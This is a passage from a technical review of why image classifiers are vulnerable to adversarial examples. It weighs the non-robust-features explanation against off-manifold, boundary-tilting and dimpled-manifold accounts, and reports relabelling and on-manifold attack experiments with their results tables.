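With C = 2 and two directions that each have a variance of 1, the increase is 6. With variances of 1.4 and 0.6, it is about 36, and almost all of it comes from the direction with the smaller variance. For a given total variance, the increase is smallest when the data spread equally in every direction.

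Adversarial training in this model still finds the correct centres of the two clouds. But it overestimates their spread, so the classifier gives less weight to the directions in which the clouds are narrow, and the effect grows as the attacker is allowed larger changes. Ilyas and colleagues therefore see robust training as a way to impose a human idea of which inputs are similar. On their account, adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon", because people chose the distance measure that makes the changes count as small.

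Results for Gaussian data don't always hold for photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that, in a simple Gaussian task, a classifier trained on data that an arbitrarily strong attacker has altered can still reach perfect test accuracy, even if almost all the data are in effect mislabelled. This result does not hold for CIFAR-10. The toy models show that accurate learning can produce adversarial examples, but experiments on images are needed to show that this happens in image classifiers.

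### Rebuilding the training pictures

Ilyas and colleagues tried to make one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They could not edit features directly, so they used trained networks as a guide. A network's last hidden layer turns a picture into a list of numbers, which the final layer uses to compute the label. Ilyas and colleagues treated those numbers as the features the network uses.

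To build the robust dataset, the researchers took an adversarially trained network and a training picture, say of a frog. They picked another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps until the network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of the frog. They labelled the result "frog" and repeated this for the whole training set. They built the non-robust dataset the same way, but with an ordinary network. The pictures in the non-robust dataset still looked like the ones they started from, so most of their labels seem wrong to a person.

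They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each dataset and tested them on the original test pictures. Their attacks limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 steps out of 255 in all 3,072 values, or much larger changes in a few of them.

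| Training set and method | Untouched pictures | Attack, limit 0.25 | Attack, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust dataset, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset produced a fairly robust network, so the training method alone cannot explain the fragility. That network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. In their 2026 replication, Crawford and colleagues found a larger gap. Their network trained on a robust dataset kept 42.2% accuracy when each brightness value could change by up to 3 steps, but only 2.0% when it could change by up to 8, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the "robust" pictures still contain non-robust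 features, which the new network learns. If so, the procedure separates the two kinds of feature only roughly. Ilyas and colleagues had to assume that adjusting the features a network uses leaves all the others unrelated to the label.

### Learning from wrong labels

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tests more directly whether attacks alter predictive features:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures.
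2. Choose a target class for each training picture.
3. Alter the picture slightly, using PGD, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the altered picture with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures, and test it on untouched pictures with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose each target class at random. In the other, they always chose the class after the picture's own in the list, so all the cats had one wrong label and all the dogs had another. To a person, the new training sets look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

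The new network classified natural pictures far better than chance. If the attacks had exploited meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned those quirks, which would not help it classify natural pictures. Ilyas and colleagues found this result on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad animal classes. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, as did Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. The table gives accuracy on untouched test pictures, where guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet.

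| Experiment | Random targets | Fixed targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | 87.9% | 64.4% |
| Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Kumano and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% |

The fixed-target scores are lower, but they are stronger evidence. With random targets, what a person sees in a picture is almost unrelated to its label, so a network can ignore it with little effect on training accuracy. With fixed targets, the visible content predicts the new label perfectly. A network could fit its training set by learning, for example, that pictures of cats go with the label after "cat", but such rules would mislabel every test picture.

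Ilyas and colleagues found that their fixed-target network gave the correct class for 43.7% of the test pictures and followed the misleading rule, giving the next class in the list, for only 16.2%. They then rebuilt the dataset with changes computed from an adversarially trained network. These changes should contain few non-robust features. A network trained on the rebuilt dataset followed the misleading rule on 65.5% of test pictures and was correct on 5.8%. So the result depends on which network the changes come from, as the feature view predicts.

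The fixed-target network scored 44% and the random-target network 55% on CIFAR-10.1, a set of similar pictures that other researchers had collected later. What the networks had learned from the altered pictures still worked after a modest natural shift in the data.

Small changes can teach a network predictive features that outweigh the visible ones, but this fixed-target result does not hold for every dataset and every kind of change. Kumano and colleagues got a score of 38.4% on handwritten digits when they limited the straight-line distance, but only 10.3%, about chance, when they limited the change to each pixel. When the attack could alter only a few pixels, the score was 0.71%, so the network had learned the misleading rule almost perfectly.

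The experiment also supports the view that adversarial examples transfer between networks because different networks rely on the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five different designs on the fixed-target dataset. The designs that learned most from it were also, when trained in the ordinary way, the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

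### Robust features that leak in

An attack can also change a robust feature slightly, and a new network might learn from that change. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain how in *Discussion and Author Responses*, using a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Suppose an attacker can move the feature by only 0.1, which makes it robust. If half the pictures of each animal are labelled "cat" at random, the feature averages 0 among pictures with that label. The attack raises this average to 0.1 and lowers the average among pictures labelled "dog" to −0.1, so the feature now weakly predicts the correct animal for each label. With fixed targets, however, every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog. The attack moves the feature from −1 to −0.9, which still indicates a dog even though the label is "cat".

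Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a new linear classifier on only the ten features of a robust linear classifier. It scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the random-target dataset and 6.81% when trained on the fixed-target dataset, which is below the 10% expected by chance. The network trained on the full random-target dataset scored 63.3%, though Goh mistakenly compares the 23.5% with 88%, the figure for Restricted ImageNet. After subtracting chance from both scores, robust features can account for about a quarter of the random-target network's success. More complex robust features might account for more. The share could also be smaller, because Goh tested for robustness to changes half as large as those in the datasets, and some of the ten features may not survive the larger changes.

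Goh accepts that non-robust features probably explain most of the fixed-target result. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they created the fixed-target dataset partly to deal with leakage. The leakage objection still weakens the random-target result, which has the higher scores.

### Contaminated features

A second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), shows that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. Suppose one feature has a usefulness of 0.9, and an attacker can move it by only 0.1. A second feature is unrelated to the label, but the attacker can move it by 3. Adding the two and rescaling the sum to a variance of 1 gives a feature with a usefulness of about 0.64 on ordinary inputs and about −1.56 under attack. This combined feature meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although all of its predictive power comes from the robust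 feature and nearly all of its fragility comes from the useless one.

A network with contaminated features of this kind would have learned something sound but mixed in something irrelevant. Its failures would be closer to bugs than to correct use of the data. So it matters which kind of non-robust feature real networks rely on, and the definition alone does not determine this.

Engstrom and colleagues agree that the definition allows contaminated features but argue that the fixed-target experiment rules them out as the main explanation. An attack on such a feature would reverse only the useless part. The predictive part would stay the same and so be paired with the wrong label, and a network trained on the result would do badly on the test set. This is a good argument, though it relies on the experiment to make a distinction that the theory does not. Goh says that finding a definition that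 makes this distinction is an open problem.

Goh also looked for non-robust features in the CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. Goh treated each of the main directions of variation in the data as a feature, and measured how well it predicted the label and how robust it was. No single direction was both useful and clearly non-robust, but adding up many fragile and nearly useless directions produced a useful, non-robust feature, much as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

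### Copying a network through its mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questions whether the experiments need adversarial changes. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test pictures correctly. He used it to label the 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, wrongly labelled pictures scored 49.7% on the test set.

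Wallace explains this as distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from the other's labels. Even wrong labels contain information about the network that assigned them. In a more extreme case, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits.

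In another test, Wallace gave random labels to 32 random points, so there was no pattern to find. He trained a small network to fit them, made adversarial examples from it, and trained a second network on those examples, each paired with its wrong label. The second network gave the original label for 23 of the 32 points, where guessing would average 16. A network can evidently learn something from adversarial examples even if the network used to make them had only memorised its data. But Wallace tested the second network on the points that the first had memorised, whereas the picture experiments used test pictures that neither network had seen.

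Engstrom and colleagues reply that distillation is close to their own explanation. Their results hold across different network designs, so the new network must be learning the old one's features rather than copying its parameters. Those features must also predict the labels of new pictures, or the new network would do badly on them. In Wallace's main experiment, a half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green with frogs. A network trained on many such mistakes would learn the association, which does help to recognise frogs. They also point to adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran, another commenter, from which a new network learns almost nothing useful, even though their labels also come from a trained network.

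The reply is convincing for the fixed-target dataset. A half-trained network's mistakes can pass on visible patterns such as a green background, but in this dataset the visible patterns lead to wrong answers, so any useful knowledge the new network gets from the old one must come through the small changes. Wallace's experiments still show that learning from wrong labels is not in itself evidence of non-robust features.

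### What a perturbation contains

Kumano and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of how a change that looks like noise can teach a network about a class. They consider a network with one hidden layer that separates two classes, say frogs (y = +1) and trucks (y = −1). Its training pictures x<sub>k</sub> are nearly orthogonal, which means that they have almost no overlap with each other. After long training, the network in effect adds up a new picture's similarities to the frogs and subtracts its similarities to the trucks. The most effective small change towards "frog" is then

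$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\left\lVert \sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k \right\rVert}$$

where each λ<sub>k</sub> is a positive weight and ε is the size limit. This is a faint blend of all the frogs minus a faint blend of all the trucks. It looks like noise because so many pictures overlap in it.

In the relabelled dataset, every picture labelled "frog" contains this blend, and every picture labelled "truck" contains its negative. If the labels are random, the visible contents of the pictures mostly cancel out over the whole dataset, but the blend does not. The new network therefore learns nearly the same boundary between frogs and trucks as the old one, except around test pictures that closely resemble a few of the training pictures.

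The theory even predicts that a network can learn from perturbations added to random noise instead of natural images. Kumano and colleagues tested this and got accuracies of 27.9% on handwritten digits and 30.2% on pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 10.2%, no better than chance.

The proof applies only to nearly orthogonal images and to changes much smaller than researchers use in practice. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, removed both restrictions by assuming a very wide network. They proved that the old and new networks agree on an input if two simpler functions agree on it and it is far enough from the boundaries of both. The required width grows with the square of the number of input values, which for CIFAR-10 would mean millions of hidden units, though about 100 were enough in tests on artificial data.

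Neither proof shows whether the class information in a perturbation is non-robust. A blend of whole training pictures also contains traces of their robust features, and the earlier paper explicitly does not address the question. Its result for the case where every label is flipped, which corresponds to the fixed-target experiment, depends on the assumption that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features. The theory explains why a network can learn from perturbations, but the evidence that it learns non-robust features still comes from the experiments.

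The important result of the relabelling experiments is that the new network classifies natural pictures correctly. Showing that perturbations for different labels are easy to tell apart would not be enough. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a linear rule can sort one-step perturbations by label even when they come from a network whose parameters are still close to their random starting values. Such a network has learned almost nothing about the data, so its perturbations can hardly contain predictive features.

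### How much the view claims

Engstrom and colleagues say they did not intend to claim that "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs." They accept that adversarial examples can also arise from overfitting, where a network learns chance patterns in a limited training set, and from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. They also deny that the dataset is solely responsible, since some network designs may be unable to learn certain fragile features.

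"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argues that fixing a network's quirks would not be enough to protect it from attack. A network with no quirks would still be vulnerable if it relied on features that predict the label but that small changes to the input can reverse. A score near zero under attack would show which features such a network's answers depend on, but not that the network was wrong about how those features relate to the labels in the data.

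## The view that adversarial examples are artifacts off the data manifold

On the feature view, attackers alter patterns that predict the label. According to rival explanations, attacks push a picture off the data manifold, into a region that contains no natural pictures and where training did little to determine the network's answers. If so, a failure under attack reveals very little about what the network learned from its training data.

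### Directions the data never use

A CIFAR-10 picture is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, with one dimension for each brightness value. Almost every point in this space looks like coloured static. Natural pictures vary in far fewer ways, and the data manifold is the low-dimensional surface that they lie on or near. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, define the codimension as the dimension of the space minus that of the manifold, which is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are black in every picture. Thickening a stroke moves a digit along the manifold, but turning a corner pixel slightly grey moves it off.

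Near any one picture, a smooth manifold is almost flat, so a perturbation δ splits into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it:

$$\delta = \delta_{\text{on}} + \delta_{\text{off}}, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert^2 = \lVert\delta_{\text{on}}\rVert^2 + \lVert\delta_{\text{off}}\rVert^2$$

A classifier only has to be right on the manifold to score perfectly on natural pictures, but it must be right at every point within ε of the manifold to resist all perturbations of length up to ε. These points form a tube that extends in all 3,072 dimensions, however small ε is, and ordinary training pictures lie only at its centre.

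Suppose the data sit at +1 or −1 on one axis, depending on their class, and at 0 in every other direction. A linear classifier computes the score

$$s(x) = x_1 + v \cdot x_{\text{off}}$$

and uses its sign as the answer. The weight on the data axis is 1, and v contains the leftover weights in all the other directions, which have a combined length of 10. Since x<sub>off</sub> is 0 for all the data, v has no effect on them and accuracy is 100%. Along the data axis, the boundary between the classes is at a distance of 1. Through the whole space, it is only

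$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.0995$$

away. The shortest perturbation that reaches it moves a point by 0.099 off the manifold and by 0.0099 along it. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation would typically have to be about 55 times as long to have the same effect.

Training does not correct the leftover weights. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, and in the unused directions that input is 0 for every training example, so the gradient there is 0 and v keeps its starting value. With 3,071 unused directions, random starting weights of about 0.18 each give v a length of 10. More data of the same kind would not help. Longer training can increase the weight on the data axis, which makes v matter less, but this growth slows as the loss approaches zero.

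Although the data don't affect v, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, would eventually bring it close to zero. Without weight decay, the first layer's weights on unused inputs also keep their starting values in a fully connected network with several layers, but changes in the later layers can amplify or dampen their effect.

This classifier makes no errors on the data. Its leftover weights do not correspond to a useful feature, because v · x<sub>off</sub> is the same for every data point and so cannot predict anything. An attack that uses these weights would be an adversarial bug, meaning an adversarial example that exploits a quirk of one trained model rather than a predictive feature of the data.

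### Tilted boundaries

In the weight example, the boundary is tilted so steeply that it passes close to the data. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) proposed this tilting as the general cause of adversarial examples. The paper begins with a task that has no adversarial examples. In each picture, the left half is random noise, and the right half is all black for one class and all white for the other. A linear support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the closest training examples, learned to ignore the left half. An attack on it turns the right half of a black picture grey and then white, so the picture actually changes class. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce adversarial examples.

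Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the pictures with pure noise. When the classifier had to fit every training picture, including the noise, its boundary turned by 87° and it became vulnerable to barely visible changes. The boundary turned by only 3° in a version that was allowed to misclassify some training pictures.

Tilting costs little accuracy if the data vary little in the direction of the tilt, and none if they do not vary at all. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in the original direction and variance v<sub>z</sub> in the direction of the tilt. Increasing the tilt from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the classifier's answer for a share

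$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{v_z}\,\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{v_z}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

of the data. If v<sub>z</sub> is one millionth, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the answer for only 0.2% of the data, but it brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

Such a tilt can improve accuracy. In the earlier example with two measurements, the most accurate rule had a steeply tilted boundary because it gave 40 times as much weight to the second measurement, which varied little and separated the classes well. Tanay and Griffin therefore distinguish tilt that improves accuracy from further tilt that only fits chance patterns in the training set. They suggested that deep networks have boundaries that are tilted too far. If so, adversarial examples for these networks are a symptom of overfitting, and better regularisation, which discourages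 a model from fitting its training data too closely, should remove the strongest of them.

The prediction held for linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. As regularisation weakened, the angle of the boundary rose from 4° to 83°, and the error on test digits was lowest at an intermediate angle. The boundary never tilted in directions where the data did not vary at all, so such a classifier would have no leftover weights in the example above.

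However, regularisation worked only when the classifier used the pixel values directly. In one test, Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits to have equal variance in every direction. Tiny numerical errors in directions where the digits should not have varied then dominated the classifier. It misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, but changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ could reverse its answers. Tanay and Griffin knew of no effective way to regularise deep networks. Adversarial training may be one, since *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that it removes the tilt in low-variance directions, so that any remaining adversarial examples stay closer to the manifold.

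### More ways off the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that high codimension is a key source of vulnerability because it gives attackers more directions to choose from. They trained networks to separate two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3, in spaces of increasing dimension. The extra coordinates were always 0, so the distance between the classes stayed the same, but the networks became steadily less robust.

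Nearly all the adversarial perturbations pointed off the circles. With 10 off-manifold directions, 97% of the perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular, compared with about 41% of random directions. With 500, 93% were, but this is weak evidence because almost all random directions in such a space are too.

High codimension does not make every classifier vulnerable. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, withstood the networks' adversarial examples in any number of dimensions. Moving a point straight out of the plane of the circles adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training example, so the closest example stays the same. Unlike the trained networks, the nearest-neighbour classifier gives sensible answers off the manifold without training data there.

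The theory also predicts that adversarial training needs many examples. Adversarial training protects a ball of radius ε around each training picture, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that these balls cover a shrinking share of the tube as codimension grows. For a 20-dimensional manifold, their upper bound on this share falls by a factor of about 1,000 each time the codimension doubles. They tested the prediction on points from two parallel planes. The nearest-neighbour classifier was perfectly robust with 450 training points, while adversarially trained networks were less robust even with 6,498.

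Evidence from real data is less favourable to this view. If unused dimensions were the main problem, removing them before training should help. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, cite earlier experiments in which compressing the data this way did not make classifiers robust.

### Dimples

In the weight example, training ignores the unused directions, but Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that real training uses them. In their account, the boundary first moves quickly towards the manifold until the two almost coincide. It then slowly develops shallow dimples, so that it passes just below pictures of cats, for example, and just above pictures of guacamole. Very shallow dimples are enough because the network's score also comes to change steeply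 in the perpendicular direction.

On this account, moving a picture of a cat slightly downwards takes it across the decision boundary. The change looks like noise because it is roughly perpendicular to the direction of the guacamole pictures. Adversarial training deepens the dimples but leaves the boundary otherwise similar, whereas on the feature view it makes the network rely on different features.

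Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on points along a line or in a plane. For a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the decision boundary. This distance fell quickly, then levelled off, as the model predicts, though it was already small before training.

The model also offers an explanation for the relabelling experiments, in which networks learned from slightly altered pictures with wrong labels. Suppose the first network's boundary passes 0.1 below a cat. The attack moves the cat down by 0.2, and the researchers label it "guacamole". The second network must put this altered cat on the guacamole side, so its boundary passes 0.1 above the altered cat, where the first network's boundary was. The second network therefore classifies an unaltered cat correctly.

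Shamir and colleagues say that this explanation need not contradict the feature view, and suggest that off-manifold directions correspond to non-robust features. But a direction in which the data do not vary at all predicts nothing, so it cannot correspond to a non-robust feature.

To test the model on pictures, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the picture from it. They ran PGD without restrictions, only along the approximate manifold, and only perpendicular to it. The table shows how far each restricted attack had to move a picture, as a multiple of the distance for the unrestricted attack. The last column shows how far the on-manifold attack would have to move a picture if the network were equally sensitive in all directions.

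| Dataset | Manifold dimensions / all dimensions | Off-manifold attack | On-manifold attack | On-manifold attack, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 1.03 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 1.02 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks restricted to off-manifold directions needed barely larger perturbations than unrestricted attacks, while attacks restricted to the manifold needed perturbations several times as large. But CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the on-manifold perturbations were larger than expected if the network were equally sensitive in all directions. The results show that ordinary training does not suppress a network's sensitivity to off-manifold changes, but they give little support to the stronger claim that training increases it.

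The on-manifold attacks produced more meaningful changes. One turned a plane into a bird by colouring it and shortening its wings. This fits the idea that the manifold contains the variations people notice.

Shamir and colleagues name transfer between networks as the main open problem for their model. The feature view explains transfer more easily, because networks trained on similar data can be expected to learn the same predictive features, while there is no obvious reason for their leftover weights to agree. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, still treats the dimpled manifold as a hypothesis.

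### Directions that training reaches too late

Haldar and colleagues use "off-manifold" more broadly, for any direction in which the data vary little, even if it helps to predict the label. Their example is a classifier that tells birds from insects. Wing length varies a great deal and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies much less, but it distinguishes birds from insects in these difficult cases. A boundary that gave enough weight to the beak would be accurate and robust.

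Gradient descent is slow to find this boundary. Its steps must be small enough to avoid overshooting in the direction where the loss curves most sharply, and the loss curves more sharply in directions where the data vary more. Suppose the loss is quadratic and curves 100 times as sharply for the wing-length weight as for the beak weight. A step that corrects the wing-length weight then removes only 1% of the error in the beak weight, so halving that error takes 69 steps. The network may soon classify all the training examples correctly while its boundary still passes close to many of them.

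This version predicts that ordinary networks will become more robust if they train for longer, or with methods that adjust each step to the curvature. Haldar and colleagues report large improvements from both, though smaller ones in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Neither remedy would work in the weight example, where the gradient in the unused directions is exactly zero.

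Haldar and colleagues agree with the feature view that low-variance directions can be predictive, but they explain fragility differently. The classifier in the bird example is fragile because it does not yet rely enough on one of these directions, whereas a classifier in the model with many weak clues is fragile because it relies on them.

### How much of the space a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, whether or not they look like anything to a person. For CIFAR-10, they included every input for which the network gives the class a probability above 0.9. To sample these inputs, they started from random static and adjusted the pixels until the probability passed that threshold.

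Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio,

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λ<sub>j</sub> is the variance of the samples in the j-th of their main directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. A second measure estimates the dimension from each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower limit for regions of high dimension.

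For an ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural pictures of a single class. The nearest-neighbour measure was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural pictures. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar gap for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The region that CLIP matched to a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

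If a region fills nearly all of the space, any picture should be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with an ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in a cube that has D dimensions and sides of length 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + g^2$$

where g is the amount by which √(d/6) exceeds the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, or 0 if it does not exceed it. The expected squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance. With D = 3,072, d = 20 and radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, the result is about 509, almost the same as for two random points, which is 512. For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives about 11, although Salvatore and colleagues report about 50.

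Even a squared distance of 11 is too far for a real attack, which can cover at most 3 if each brightness value can change by at most 8/255. The toy model explains why regions of higher dimension are closer, but not why real attacks can reach them.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by their accuracy under attack. More robust networks had lower-dimensional class regions that were further from random static. The squared distance ranged from almost zero to about 600. The same pattern appeared in a smaller set of ImageNet networks.

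Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, 25 times the figure for natural pictures, and most samples from their regions still looked like noise. Recognisable objects appeared only in the classes with the lowest dimensions. A network with 71% accuracy under attack produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, while one with 43% accuracy under attack had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016 and produced no recognisable objects.

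These correlations do not show that high dimension causes vulnerability. The sampling procedure resembles an attack that starts from static. If a network is easy to fool, tiny changes are enough and the samples remain almost pure static. A million samples of pure static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. A more robust network requires larger changes, which are likely to give the samples more structure and a lower ratio. The participation ratio may therefore partly measure robustness. In the strict geometric sense, each of these regions has all 3,072 dimensions, because a network that is confident about an input remains confident after a small enough change in any direction.

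Salvatore and colleagues also argue that if non-robust features were the only cause of adversarial examples, robust networks would ignore those features, but their class regions would not shrink in so many dimensions at once. This argument is not decisive, because a network that ignored thousands of weak features would also respond to changes in far fewer directions.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

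If attacks worked only by leaving the manifold, an attack confined to the manifold would fail. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, using a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They generated pictures of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with random shifts, rotations, slants and changes in size.

They first attacked the pixels in the usual way. For almost every adversarial example, the closest point on the manifold was the original picture, so the attack had moved the picture off the manifold at nearly a right angle. This supports the off-manifold view.

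Stutz and colleagues then searched for adversarial examples by changing only the settings that generate each picture, such as the angle of rotation, so that every altered picture stayed on the manifold. Such examples existed but were much harder to find. They also found them for handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, where they had to approximate the manifold. These included an 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar.

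An on-manifold attack must not change the correct answer. Stutz and colleagues require the original class to remain the most probable one, judged by how often pictures like the altered one belong to each class. They object that the model of Tsipras and colleagues breaks this rule. In the earlier numerical version, the strong feature favours the original class by 19 to 1, but after the attack the 10,000 weak features typically favour the other class by about 3,000 to 1. Combining these odds, about 157 natural inputs that look like this belong to the other class for every one that belongs to the original. A classifier that switches its answer is therefore following the data correctly, and the switch counts as an error only because the model assumes that the true class has stayed the same.

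Stutz and colleagues regard on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary generalisation errors, meaning realistic new pictures that the network gets wrong. Training on them improved accuracy on normal test pictures. Adding ordinary training data also improved accuracy, but it hardly affected robustness to the usual attacks. On-manifold examples and the usual attacks therefore seem to reveal separate weaknesses.

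On-manifold adversarial examples matter more for whether a network tracks causal structure. Rotating a letter changes one cause of the picture, its orientation, but not which letter it is, much as an intervention would. If the network then misclassifies the letter, a lack of data off the manifold cannot explain the error, because the rotated picture could really occur.

High codimension is not necessary for adversarial examples either. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained on data from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Each sphere has codimension one, meaning only one direction leads off it, yet they found adversarial examples on the spheres themselves. They attributed these to high-dimensional geometry, in which even a small error rate leaves most points close to an error. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell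 describe the spheres as under-sampled, and note that in their own experiment with circles, adversarial examples appeared even when the network classified the whole manifold correctly.

### Measuring the manifold

Outside artificial datasets, nobody knows exactly where the manifold is. For pictures of planes and cars from CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues used an approximation with 128 dimensions, while Salvatore and colleagues estimate that a single class has only 10 or 20. For handwritten characters, Stutz and colleagues used a flat surface through each picture's 50 nearest neighbours. The same perturbation can count as more or less on-manifold depending on the approximation.

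The approximation can also be too coarse for such small changes. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 picture and its reconstruction by the autoencoder, whereas the adversarial perturbations had an average length of about 0.3. They also give a mean squared error that implies a distance of about 0.55. By either figure, the original pictures are on average further from the approximate manifold than from their adversarial examples. The method assumes that the true manifold runs in the same directions at the picture as the approximate one does at the reconstruction, which they could not check on real photographs.

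Photographs may not have a clear division between directions on and off the manifold. Camera noise makes them vary a little in every direction, so, unlike in the weight example, few directions are completely unused. A direction with low variance might carry useful information, like the beak, or only noise. Both the feature view and the off-manifold view are therefore consistent with the finding that attacks leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. Choosing between them requires testing whether the changes made by an attack help to classify new pictures. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned almost nothing useful, which suggests that some of these changes do not help.

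## Experiments that separate the two explanations

The feature view concerns what a perturbation contains, and the off-manifold view concerns where it leads. An attack can therefore fit both views, only one of them, or neither. All four combinations are possible:

| | The altered input could occur naturally | The altered input lies off the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| The attack changes a predictive feature | Ten thousand weak clues, each shifted by 4% of its standard deviation | A point pushed off a thin line, along a measurement that predicts the class |
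| The attack changes no predictive feature | A letter rotated by an angle unrelated to which letter it is | A point moved in unused directions, where a network has leftover weights |

In the earlier thin-line example, each input has two measurements, and the second is always one tenth of the first. Both are positive for one class and negative for the other. A classifier uses only the sign of the second measurement, so an attacker can change its output by moving the point (1, 0.1) to (1, −0.1). The second measurement predicts the class perfectly, but changing it alone moves the point off the line, at an angle of 84° to it.

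### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for adversarial examples that exploit one network's quirks and nothing else. Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same data and added their average loss on the correct class y to the usual targeted loss of the attacked network f:

$$L(f, x', y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

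An attack that minimises this sum must fool f without fooling the other ten. Nakkiran then tested the altered pictures on a freshly trained network and used them to repeat the fixed-target relabelling experiment, in which a new network learns from altered pictures labelled with the next class in the list.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the attacked network | Fools a fresh network | New network gives the correct class | New network gives the next class |
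|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
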